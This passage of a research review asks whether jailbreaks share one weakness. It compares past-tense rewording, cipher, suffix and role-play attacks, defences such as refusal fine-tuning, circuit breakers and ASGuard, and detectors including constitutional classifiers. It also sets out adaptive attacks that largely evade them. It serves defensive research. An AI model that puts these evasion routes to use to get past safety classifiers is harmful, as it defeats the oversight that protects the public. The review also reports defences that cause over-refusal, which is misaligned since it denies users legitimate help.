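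Supporters of distinct weaknesses can point to the remainders. In the simplest shared-weakness model, success depends only on the request's refusal signal and how much the attack lowers it, so no pairing of request and attack should depart from what those two quantities predict. The remainders suggest that some pairings do, and that these pairings differ between pretraining runs. On the many-routes view, models from different runs could make the final decision in the same way but differ in how they recognise particular requests inside particular templates.

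The 100% ceiling on non-refusal rates complicates this argument because the same boost can look smaller for an easy request. For example, if a template added the same amount to the log-odds of two requests, it could raise one from 50% to 90% and the other from 95% to just over 99%. The fitted equation would count the difference as the effect of a special combination of template and request, even though only the template's strength and the requests' difficulty were involved. Fitting the log-odds instead, as in a Rasch model, would show how much of the gap remains.

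The templates are also too alike to settle whether different transformations expose the same weakness. All 91 are human-written wrappers, so the analysis can't show whether a run that is unusually vulnerable to role-play is also unusually vulnerable to ciphers.

### How far the results extend

The largest models in the study have 1 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial chatbots have. Repeating the experiment with larger models would take a lot of computing time. Chang and colleagues cite about 15,000 GPU-hours for each pretraining run at 7 billion parameters. Larger models might agree more from run to run. Angell and colleagues found a closer link between similarity and transfer in their larger models, but they did not test repeated runs.

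All 150 models also had the same family of safety training, Tülu 3, which may account for part of the common component. Models with different safety training could have less in common, which would put the figure below 0.779. But when Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples for one data recipe, the gap between the two kinds of pair hardly changed, at 0.178 compared with 0.175.

The judge missed many refusals. Its labels gave an average non-refusal rate of 52.8%, which an audit lowered to 27.8%. Models from the same run often give nearly identical answers, so the judge could repeat a mistake across them and make them seem more alike than they are. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. Without the noise correction, the gap was 0.156 with their labels and 0.203 with the judge's. The 95% interval for the gap with hand labels is 0.036 to 0.294,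 so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Repeated runs could also provide a better test of overlap between attack styles. Let v_ijk be the non-refusal rate for request i in style j on run k. Researchers could subtract the average over all runs:

d_ijk = v_ijk − average over runs of v_ij

This removes the difficulty a request has on every run but keeps whatever makes it unusually easy or hard on one run. They would also subtract each run's average for each style, so that a generally weak run wouldn't create a correlation by itself. If role-play and ciphers exploit the same weakness, a request that is unusually vulnerable to role-play on one run should also be unusually vulnerable to a cipher on that run. Controlling for difficulty within a single model can't provide this evidence. Chang and colleagues have released their safety-trained models, so other researchers could try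 the comparison, though models this small may not understand many ciphers.

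## Whether training against one attack style protects against others

When a developer discovers a jailbreak, the simplest repair is to add examples of it to the training data, each paired with a refusal. A good repair should also help against other styles if they all exploit one shared weakness, but only against closely related styles if they exploit distinct weaknesses.

Researchers asked the same question earlier about image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after small changes to it. In 2019, Daniel Kang and colleagues found that training a classifier to withstand one kind of change did not always protect it against other kinds, and sometimes made it more vulnerable to them. That year, Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh proved that, in a simple statistical setting, a classifier must give up some robustness to one kind of change to gain robustness to another.

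A language model can resist every attack by refusing everything. Training that pushes the model towards refusal on every prompt would, like steering, weaken unrelated attacks together and make the model refuse more harmless requests. Protection against a held-out attack is therefore informative only if over-refusal stays low. It also matters how closely the held-out attack resembles the training attacks, and whether it is adaptive, meaning that the attacker tuned it against the trained model.

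### The past-tense gap

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) introduced the past-tense attack in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* They had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, tried 20 rewordings of each, and counted a request as a success if any of its rewordings drew a harmful answer. They repeated the experiment with the future tense. The table gives success rates as judged by GPT-4. R2D2 is a research model trained to resist optimised suffixes.

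| Model | Plain request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

A single rewording worked for 57% of requests on GPT-4o, so repeated attempts explain only part of the rise in the success rate from 1% to 88%. Two other judges gave 65% and 73% instead of 88%.

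The same paper compares rewriting requests in the past tense with an older attack, which adds suffixes that other researchers had optimised on Vicuna. According to one judge, the suffixes worked on 47% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% with the newer GPT-4o, while the past tense worked on 47% and 65% respectively. Andriushchenko and Flammarion infer that developers can patch known attacks and still leave a model open to new ones. But GPT-4o may resist these suffixes only because it differs more from Vicuna than GPT-3.5 Turbo does, in which case suffixes optimised for GPT-4o might still work.

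They think the gap exists because the refusal training examples include few past-tense requests. Refusal training in English carries over at least partly to other languages, and they suggest that models represent a sentence similarly across languages but not across tenses. They did not look at activations to check this.

To see whether training on examples would close the gap, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50 requests. They mixed in varying proportions of ordinary conversations to limit over-refusal. The last column shows the refusal rate on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

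| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were enough to close the gap, and the protection carried over to new requests in the same style. The 2% mixture gives the clearest evidence of selective learning, because it removed two-thirds of the successes while over-refusal rose by only three points. With larger shares, the model increasingly learned to refuse the topic. The researchers did not adapt the attack to the training or test the fine-tuned models on the future tense, ciphers or role-play, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training protects against other attack styles.

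The attack also worked on 84% of requests with o1-mini and 78% with o1-preview, which write out their reasoning before answering. Summaries of this reasoning often mentioned that the request might be harmful, but the models then answered it as a question about history. This looks like a failure to act on recognised harm, which the many-routes view predicts for some attacks. However, many of the answers were too general to help an attacker much.

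### The same weakness a year later

The past-tense weakness persisted after it was published. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and OpenAI (2025) published its results for Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and its own models. One test used roughly 20 variations of each of 60 forbidden questions.

Both Claude models were generally robust but were most vulnerable to requests reworded in the past tense. Older attack styles, including unrestricted personas and long series of example dialogues, had largely stopped working on them. OpenAI's o3 resisted past-tense requests better and failed mainly on Base64, a few translations into low-resource languages and some combined attacks. Past-tense requests worked much more consistently on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI based this comparison partly on reading the answers, because its automated grader made many mistakes, particularly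 on Claude's more nuanced refusals.

The uneven pattern resembles the one in *Jailbroken*, where Claude v1.3 refused role-play attacks but answered requests encoded in Base64. We would expect this if developers fix weaknesses one at a time, starting with the best-known. But outsiders don't know which attacks either company trained against, so we can't conclude from the pattern that training against personas failed to help with past-tense attacks. Claude might have been even more vulnerable to them without that training.

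### Training against optimised suffixes

R2D2 provides a more direct test because its training is public. Its developers, who also created the HarmBench benchmark, started from Zephyr, an open-weight chat model, and trained it adversarially against suffixes found by GCG. In adversarial training, the attack keeps searching for prompts that work on the model while the model learns to refuse them.

R2D2's training is tougher than training on a fixed list of suffixes, but the model still complied with 98% of past-tense requests, more than any other model that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested. A request reworded in the past tense is very different from one with a string of meaningless characters added. They used the same rewording method for every model, so the attack was not adaptive.

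The result is weaker evidence of separate weaknesses than it seems. R2D2 also answered 23% of the plain requests, while most of the other models answered almost none, so it was poorly protected even without the change of tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not test Zephyr without the adversarial training. If Zephyr also complied with nearly all past-tense requests, the suffix training helped little. With 20 attempts per request, the training could also have moderately reduced each attempt's chance of success and still left the overall rate near 100%.

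### Circuit breakers and over-refusal

Circuit breakers are a defence that should depend less on the style of attack. They train the model to move activations linked to harmful answers to a direction perpendicular to the original one, rather than to refuse certain prompts. A harmful answer should then break down, whichever prompt led to it.

In the study that traced the past-tense attack to particular attention heads, Park and colleagues also compared circuit breakers with several other defences, including their own, ASGuard. They trained the circuit breakers on 100 past-tense prompts drawn from the same set of requests as the test, so the attack was not held out from training. Each cell in the table gives the past-tense attack's success rate, followed in brackets by the refusal rate on harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake. Representation bending, a method related to circuit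 breakers, pushes activations away from unsafe states and towards safe ones.

| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% (28.9%) | 51% (12.9%) | 38% (70.5%) | 28% (43.5%) |
| Fine-tuning, 5% refusals | 21% (50.8%) | 47% (38.8%) | 0% (89.0%) | 21% (57.9%) |
| Fine-tuning, 30% refusals | 3% (80.3%) | 0% (98.5%) | 0% (94.9%) | 8% (91.8%) |
| Circuit breakers | 0% (84.8%) | 47% (13.1%) | 36% (71.1%) | 20% (43.1%) |
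| Representation bending | 11% (77.9%) | 30% (12.2%) | 27% (84.7%) | 23% (42.8%) |
| ASGuard | 8% (66.8%) | 8% (70.5%) | 19% (88.0%) | 9% (69.2%) |

Circuit breakers barely lowered past-tense success in Qwen and Gemma. The training included this attack, so the method hardly worked on these models, rather than working but failing to generalise. In Llama it stopped the attack completely, but the model then refused most of the harmless prompts. Park and colleagues set the method's strength and the layers it acted on separately for each model, so other settings might have given better results.

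Every defence that brought the past-tense attack's success rate below 10% also made the model refuse at least two-thirds of the harmless prompts. These prompts are deliberately difficult, and the unmodified Gemma already refused most of them. Even so, much of the apparent protection could come from the model refusing more often in general. Fine-tuning with 5% refusals also lowered Gemma's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 72.2 to 43.1.

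### When training teaches only the form of an attack

Another comparison in the same study shows that refusal training can generalize differently depending on the attack used. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on refusals of three attacks, one at a time, always with 30% refusals and 70% ordinary conversations. They measured how often the model refused toxic prompts that contained no jailbreak.

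| Training attack | Success of that attack | Toxic prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.5% | 28.9% |
| Past tense | 42% → 3% | 91.9% | 80.3% |
| Optimised suffix | 15% → 2% | 66.1% | 2.3% |
| Logical expression | 30% → 0% | 59.3% | 1.6% |

Training on past-tense requests made the model refuse more prompts of every kind. Training on suffixes or logical expressions stopped those attacks almost completely, but made the model refuse far fewer toxic prompts written in plain language. It had apparently learned to refuse the unusual format and, from the ordinary conversations in its training data, to answer anything that looked normal.

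The difference probably comes from how easy each attack is to recognise. The model can learn to spot a meaningless string or a page of logical symbols by its format, but a past-tense request has the same format as a harmless question. If this is right, the breadth of protection depends on which shortcuts the model can learn from the training data, as well as on how many weaknesses it has. The result also resembles the finding that making image classifiers robust to one change can make them less robust to another.

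### From the past tense to two other attacks

ASGuard is designed to avoid such shortcuts. It first learns multipliers that rescale the outputs of the attention heads linked to the past-tense attack, so that the model refuses. It then fine-tunes the rest of the model on refusals with these multipliers in place, which forces the model to learn to refuse without relying on those heads. Finally, it removes the multipliers.

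After this training on the past tense alone, the success rate on Llama fell from 15% to 1% for optimised suffixes and from 30% to 15% for logical expressions. When Park and colleagues built the defence separately for each of these attacks, the rates were 1% and 13%, so training on a different style worked almost as well as training on the attack itself. Both attacks look quite unlike a change of tense, so this seems to be strong evidence of a shared weakness.

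Over-refusal weakens the evidence that this protection carries over to other attacks. The past-tense version of ASGuard raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless prompts from 28.9% to 66.8%, and a model this ready to refuse should resist many attacks. When the researchers ran the same procedure on ten random heads from outside the circuits as a control, the past-tense attack's success rate fell to 5%, lower than with the circuit heads, but the model refused 89.0% of the harmless prompts. Choosing the circuit heads seems to have made the repair more selective but not stronger. Park and colleagues do not say whether they optimised new suffixes against the repaired model, and they tested the carry-over only in Llama.

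### Teaching a model the parts of an attack

If jailbreaks combine a limited number of basic tricks, a model could learn those tricks instead of each complete attack. Pu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface-Level Detection*, analysed 13 jailbreak methods and reduced them to 21 operations, such as replacing words or translating the text. They then trained models to reason about the prompt as a whole before answering. If something looks odd, the model examines the suspicious parts, identifies the operations that might be hiding the request, and works out what the user is asking for.

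The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from worked examples of this reasoning. In the second, it tries out its own reasoning and earns a reward of up to two points:

r = R_acc + R_logic

R_acc is 1 if the final response is correct, and R_logic is 1 if another model judges the reasoning to be consistent. There is also a bonus for naming an operation that is not on the original list:

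bonus = min(αH, |r̃| / κ)

Here H is the model's average uncertainty over the words that name the operation, r̃ is the reward after normalisation, and α and κ are constants. The bonus encourages the model to look for unfamiliar tricks, and the cap stops the bonus from outweighing the reward for a correct answer.

The table shows attack success on Qwen2.5 7B after each stage. The training operations cover the first two attacks, and Pu and colleagues treat the other four as unseen.

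| Attack | No defence | Worked examples | With standard rewards | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM (nested scenario) | 93.9% | 3.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| CodeAttack (code) | 78.7% | 4.6% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Function calls | 88.3% | 12.9% | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| FlipAttack (reversed text) | 94.4% | 32.7% | 21.8% | 6.3% |
| SeqAR (series of characters) | 93.2% | 27.9% | 16.1% | 4.1% |
| QueryAttack (query language) | 91.1% | 24.9% | 13.5% | 3.9% |

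After training on the worked examples alone, the familiar attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time and the unseen ones 13% to 33% of the time. This training had also removed most of the unseen attacks' successes, and the second stage nearly eliminated the remaining gap between familiar and unseen styles.

Over-refusal does not explain this improvement. On a test of harmless but difficult prompts, the refusal rate fell from 15.1% to 8.2% in Qwen and from 11.9% to 6.9% in Llama 3.1 8B. General helpfulness scores dropped by about one point in both models.

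However, the unseen attacks may have been partly familiar. For instance, Pu and colleagues list inversion among their basic operations, and FlipAttack works by reversing text. They also varied which attacks supplied the training operations. Operations from nested scenarios and code together protected well against the remaining attacks, while those from PAIR and FlipAttack together protected less well. The researchers suggest that hiding a request inside a scenario or a program resembles hiding it in a function call, whereas reversing text is a different kind of trick. If so, protection spreads among related attacks.

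The published attacks in this test were not redesigned to mislead the model's new reasoning, and the researchers leave multi-turn attacks for later work. A rival defence, SafeDecoding, also raises doubts about how much the list of operations matters. It adjusts the probabilities of the words the model might produce, without analysing the attack, yet it achieved much of the same protection, keeping the success rates of all six attacks in the table between 5% and 11% in Qwen.

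### Training on plain harmful requests

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ATTENTIONSWITCH*, went further and trained a defence without any jailbreaks. Their method leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns to turn some attention heads up or down. For each selected head, it multiplies the output at every token of the prompt by

m = exp[λ tanh(q · w/√d + b)]

Here q is the head's normalised query, the vector that determines which other tokens the head draws on, d is the length of q, and the method learns w and b. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1 and the researchers set λ to log 5, a head's output can shrink to a fifth of its size or grow to five times it. The method selects 20% of the heads and learns their multipliers at the same time.

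In one experiment, the training data consisted of 15 plain harmful requests with refusals and 15 harmless requests with ordinary answers. Across five models and nine kinds of harmful prompt, the defended models rejected 96.44% of prompts. Without the defence, the models rejected between 43% and 87%, or about 71% on average, so the average share that got through fell from about 29% to under 4%.

The nine kinds of prompt are less varied than they sound, because six are strings found by automated search. The other three are the plain harmful request, PAIR, and jailbreaks written by people. Obidov and colleagues also trained separate versions on human-written jailbreaks alone and on GCG suffixes alone. The table shows average rejection rates across the five models, calculated from their results for each model.

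| Harmful training examples | Human-written jailbreaks | GCG suffixes | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 57.2% | 69.5% | 48.9% |
| Plain requests | 94.4% | 95.6% | 93.8% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 98.9% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| GCG suffixes | 93.7% | 98.1% | 92.3% |

Training on one attack style protected best against that style, but most of the protection carried over to the others. Suffix training removed about 85% of the failures on human-written jailbreaks, compared with 97% for training on those jailbreaks. The gap was smaller for suffix attacks, where training on human-written jailbreaks removed 92% of failures and suffix training removed 94%.

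The defence led to few additional refusals of harmless requests. The version trained on plain requests answered 98.5% of ordinary harmless requests, compared with 99.1% without a defence. On questions that only sound dangerous, refusals rose from 8.6% to 10.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning on 30 examples, half of them from the three harmful sources, rejected almost as many attacks (96.1%), but the models then answered only 24.6% of ordinary requests.

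Adaptive attacks succeeded more often than the existing prompts used in the main test. When the researchers optimised GCG suffixes against the defended models and let PAIR respond to those models' refusals, the models rejected 85.2% of attacks on average, compared with 59.2% without a defence. The defended Llama 3.1 8B rejected 98.3% of PAIR attacks in the main test but only 78.3% in the adaptive one, not far above the undefended model's 71.5%.

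The models had refused about 90% of plain harmful requests before any training, and the training targets were based on their own refusals, so the method probably amplified an existing response instead of teaching a new one. Obidov and colleagues report that about 74% of the selected heads were the same when they repeated training with a different random seed, compared with 20% expected by chance. It would be useful to make the same comparison between training on suffixes and training on human-written jailbreaks. An overlap near 74% would suggest a common repair, and a much lower overlap would suggest separate ones.

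### Implications for the three positions

If jailbreaks exploit distinct weaknesses, training against one attack style should give only narrow protection, and the past-tense results for R2D2 and GPT-4o fit this well. But the results could also fit one shared weakness if the training never reached the shared mechanism. Fine-tuning on suffixes and logical expressions shows that this can happen, since Llama learned to refuse a format and became more willing to answer plain toxic requests. Training that teaches a model only to refuse a format can't show whether different formats exploit the same weakness.

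Training on fifteen plain requests removed most failures on both suffixes and role-play, even though the requests contained no information about either, and over-refusal hardly changed. This is harder to explain if the attack styles exploit distinct weaknesses. The recovery examples that Qi and colleagues used against prefilling also helped against suffixes. These results count against the idea that every style needs its own repair. But as with the steering experiments, stopping several styles at once doesn't show that they have the same cause.

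The many-routes view is consistent with both patterns if amplifying refusal helps when the model still recognises the harm but does much less when a cipher or a program hides it. The training by Chua and colleagues helped far more against PAIR than against CodeAttack, which may reflect this limit. Obidov and colleagues did not test ciphers, code or the past tense. Pu and colleagues did protect models against code and reversed text, but they did so by training the models to uncover the hidden request first.

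Researchers could test this by amplifying refusal in one copy of a model and training another copy to uncover hidden requests. They would adjust the two defences until both copies over-refuse equally often, then attack each copy with personas and ciphers tuned against it. If there is one shared weakness, the defence that works better against personas should also work better against ciphers. On the many-routes view, amplifying refusal should work better against personas, and training the model to uncover hidden requests should work better against ciphers. On the distinct-weakness view, neither defence should do much against a style unrelated to its training examples.

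## Whether detectors built on known attacks catch unseen ones

A developer can also add a detector, without changing the model, to block an exchange when it finds harmful content or signs of an attack. The detector may check the prompt, the answer or the model's activations. This is a different test from retraining, because a detector can stop several attack styles without repairing the model's refusals.

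A filter on answers can stop attacks that exploit unrelated weaknesses. A detector that reads prompts may do the same, either because it recognises the request inside them or because attackers tend to use similar wording. Catching an unseen attack therefore doesn't show that it shares a weakness with known ones. Failures are also hard to interpret, since many detectors are separate models and may miss an attack because of their own weaknesses.

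To get a harmful answer past a detector, an attack has to succeed twice:

P(harmful answer gets through) = P(model complies) × P(detector misses it, given that the model complies)

A detection rate measures only the second factor, and researchers sometimes compute it over all attack prompts, including those the model would have refused anyway.

### Learning from one example of each attack

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a developer could block a new jailbreak after seeing it in use. It covered six attacks: PAIR, nested scenarios, ciphers, long runs of example dialogues, gradual multi-turn attacks, and one that asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing. The defence received one successful example of each. For each attack, a language model then made 1,000 attempts to write similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests.

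The researchers fine-tuned a guard model that screens prompts on this material and an equal number of harmless prompts. They set its threshold to keep refusals of harmless prompts near their original rate. Averaged over three protected models, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% on new prompts that used the same six attacks and by 93.6% on variants missing from the training data.

The variants were fairly close to the originals. For ciphers, the training examples used a Caesar cipher or numerical character codes, and the variant used Morse code. For nested scenarios, the task changed from completing a table or a program to completing a paragraph. The multi-turn variant encoded each message, but the guard trained on all six attacks together, so its training data already included both techniques separately. Because Peng and colleagues never left a whole strategy out of training, their results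 don't show whether examples of role-play would help a guard catch ciphers.

The generated examples accounted for much of the protection. Across both test sets, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the guard was trained only on the original examples, and 1.3% of the time when it was trained on the full set of generated ones. A simpler defence, which searched prompts for text patterns from known attacks, also worked well on the same six attacks, but its effectiveness fell much more on the variants than the guard's did. The fine-tuned guard therefore probably learned something more general than the wording of its examples.

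In mid-2026, Anthropic added a classifier to Claude Fable 5 to block the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier blocks others.

### Holding out whole types of jailbreak

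A stricter test leaves an entire type of jailbreak out of the training data. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, using 1,483 jailbreak prompts and 13,735 ordinary ones. They sorted the jailbreaks by rhetorical strategy and fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to distinguish them from ordinary prompts. When every type could appear in training, the detector caught 98.3% of jailbreaks. The table shows the results when they held out one type at a time.

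| Type held out | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to act as a superior model | 100% |
| Invoking an administrator mode | 100% |
| Telling the model to simulate being jailbroken | 96% |
| Character role-play | 96% |
| Ethical appeal | 92% |

The first three types belong to one family, in which the attacker claims special privileges for the model. When the researchers held out one of these, the other two stayed in the training data. Ethical appeals give the model a moral argument for breaking its rules, and Hawkins and colleagues consider them the most distinct type in the set. They conclude that the more a jailbreak's strategy differs from the others, the less likely a detector is to catch it.

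The distinct-weakness view predicts a drop of this kind, but this one is small and depends mainly on a single type. The labels are also uncertain. The researchers' labelled set contained only ten ethical appeals, and they labelled the remaining jailbreaks with classifiers that were just over 80% accurate. Some ethical appeals may therefore have stayed in the training data when that type was held out, making it look easier to detect than it was. The role-play result is hard to interpret for a different reason: role-play was the most common type, so holding it out left the detector with the fewest examples to learn from.

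All five types are also readable English prompts, because the study excluded other languages and strings of random characters. Many of the jailbreaks mention OpenAI, ethics or guidelines, whatever their strategy. The detector could have recognised unseen types from this shared vocabulary, much as probes for harmful requests can learn surface patterns in their training data. It might do far worse on prompts written in cipher, which contain none of these words.

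### Detectors that read activations

Detectors that read a model's activations might offer better evidence about its weaknesses. Using four attack styles, Yin and colleagues found attention heads that keep responding to harm during successful jailbreaks. They used such signals to build a detector that needs no training and combines many components whose activity differs between harmful and harmless prompts. They describe its aggregate performance on public safety benchmarks as competitive, which doesn't rule out a poor result on one attack style.

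*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also uses no jailbreaks for training. At each layer, its detector finds which examples in a fixed reference set have activations closest to the new prompt's, and records how highly the harmless examples rank. A second component, trained only on harmless prompts, flags unusual sequences of these ranks from the first layer to the last.

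The detector was tested against ten attacks on four models and is described as covering both competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. On Llama 2 7B, its mean AUROC across the ten attacks was 0.94, with a standard deviation of about 0.015. There it caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

A detector of this kind flags whatever differs from ordinary prompts. Ten attacks can all do so without resembling each other, so even results across ten unseen attacks don't necessarily mean that the attacks have something in common. Zhang and colleagues propose a common pattern, in which a jailbreak starts out near harmful requests and moves towards harmless ones in later layers. But He and colleagues' probes classified most attacks as safe in the early layers. The detector could work well whichever account is correct.

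Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, trained a detector on both jailbreaks and harmless prompts. They stacked the activations for many prompts into a three-dimensional array X, indexed by prompt, token and position in the activation, and approximated it as a sum of simple patterns:

X ≈ Σ_r a_r ∘ b_r ∘ c_r

Here ∘ is the outer product, which builds an array by multiplying every combination of entries. The list a_r gives the strength of pattern r in each prompt, b_r its strength at each token, and c_r its strength at each position in the activation. A small classifier then uses the values in a_r to tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts. Kadali and Papalexakis treat jailbreaks as a single class instead of comparing styles, and they expect adding more kinds of attack to improve coverage.

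Similar patterns appeared in all the models examined, including base versions of GPT-J, Llama and Mistral. Base models haven't been trained to refuse, so jailbreaks have no trained refusal to defeat. In those models, at least, the classifier must be responding to some feature of the prompts. An activation detector can therefore recognise jailbreaks without detecting the weakness they exploit.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude write a short safety assessment after each of its responses. Claude Fable 5's assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. If a model complies with a request and then flags it, it has recognised the harm at some point, which would fit the many-routes view. But the flagged conversations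 can include ones in which Claude refused, and these figures do not separate familiar attacks from new ones.

### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers learn mainly from descriptions of harmful content. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what is and isn't allowed. A language model wrote prompts and answers for each category of content, and the researchers varied them through translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques. One classifier screens the prompt, and another scores the answer token by token and stops it if the score gets too high.

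Anthropic tested a chemical-weapons version of its classifiers on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used transformations absent from the training data. The classifiers reduced the success rate of these attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals of real user traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

The answer classifier did better on the unfamiliar attacks than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons, neither of which depends on how the attacks defeated refusal. The classifier reads only answers, and the unfamiliar attacks changed the prompts, so the answers may not have been new to it. These attacks also tended to impair the attacked model, and its garbled answers may have looked more suspicious.

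The classifiers also generalised better than refusal training to prompts written by people trying to break an earlier prototype. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of a sample of these prompts. Refusal training reduced this only to 14%, whereas adding the prompt classifier reduced it to 2% and adding both classifiers to 0.5%. In preliminary experiments, the protection from fine-tuning a model on successful attacks did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to code.

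Still, the classifiers generally became more robust when the researchers added more kinds of transformation to the training data, so training on one style was not enough to cover all the others.

Anthropic was mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work across many requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could get past the first generation of classifiers by scattering a request through harmless text or by having the model disguise its answer. The team therefore replaced the two original classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the prompt. Later versions use a first stage that needs little compute to pick out suspicious exchanges for closer inspection.

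In the newest version, the first stage is a linear probe on the model's activations. When the probe sends an exchange to the second stage, the final score is

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with an external classifier therefore helped more than combining two external classifiers, since safeguards that fail on the same prompts add little to one another.

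People tried to get four versions to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a jailbreak counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Queries | Serious jailbreaks | Per 1,000 queries | Jailbreaks answering all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
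| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| Combined classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

The newest version has the lowest rate, but the counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the payments between some rounds. The zero for the two-stage system applies only to the paid programme. Outside experts using automated tools found universal jailbreaks for the system after substantial effort.

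The newest version refused only 0.05% of real traffic in a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a detector that recognises a subject rather than an attack style can block legitimate work in that subject even when its average refusal rate is low. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false positives (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It kept the restrictions on dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

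### Attacks aimed at the detector

Held-out attacks are new to the detector, but they aren't chosen to evade it, as an adaptive attacker's are. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads). Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The 12 defences included several detectors, but not constitutional classifiers.

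Activation detectors can also miss attacks designed to evade them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attacked an earlier detector that compares a prompt's activations with a refusal direction, and estimated that harmful answers would get through 78% of the time on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna. Their own detector did much better, catching 85% of adaptive attacks on Vicuna. But they designed the attack on it themselves, and all these adaptive attacks used optimised suffixes, so an outside team might get past it with a different kind of attack.

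Anthropic tested its current deployed classifier for biological weapons in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), using 28 jailbreaks, 25 harmful prompts and three Claude models. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, and the rest included role-play, prompt injection and optimised suffixes. Most of the jailbreaks almost never got past the classifier. Some complex ciphers got past it 52% to 92% of the time, but the models then lost about a third of their ability on scientific questions. One prompt injection got past it 84% of the time on two of the models, with a smaller loss of ability.

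An automated attack that adapts to the classifier evaded it 92% to 100% of the time, and the models lost less than 5% of their ability. The evasion rates count every exchange the classifier did not block, which could include some where Claude refused, so they are not rates of harmful compliance.

An average over attack styles would hide this result. If a detector catches a share q_j of attacks in style j, a test on m styles reports

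average detection = (q_1 + q_2 + … + q_m) / m

but an attacker who can choose the style gets past the detector at a rate of

1 − min(q_1, q_2, …, q_m)

A detector can therefore generalise well to most unseen styles and still offer little protection against someone who finds the exception.

Such an exception does not show that the protected model has another weakness in how it refuses. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the automated attack influences the classifier but leaves the harmful question unchanged, so the model can ignore the added text and answer the question. If they are right, the attack exploits a flaw in the detector, and any failure by the model to refuse needs a separate explanation.
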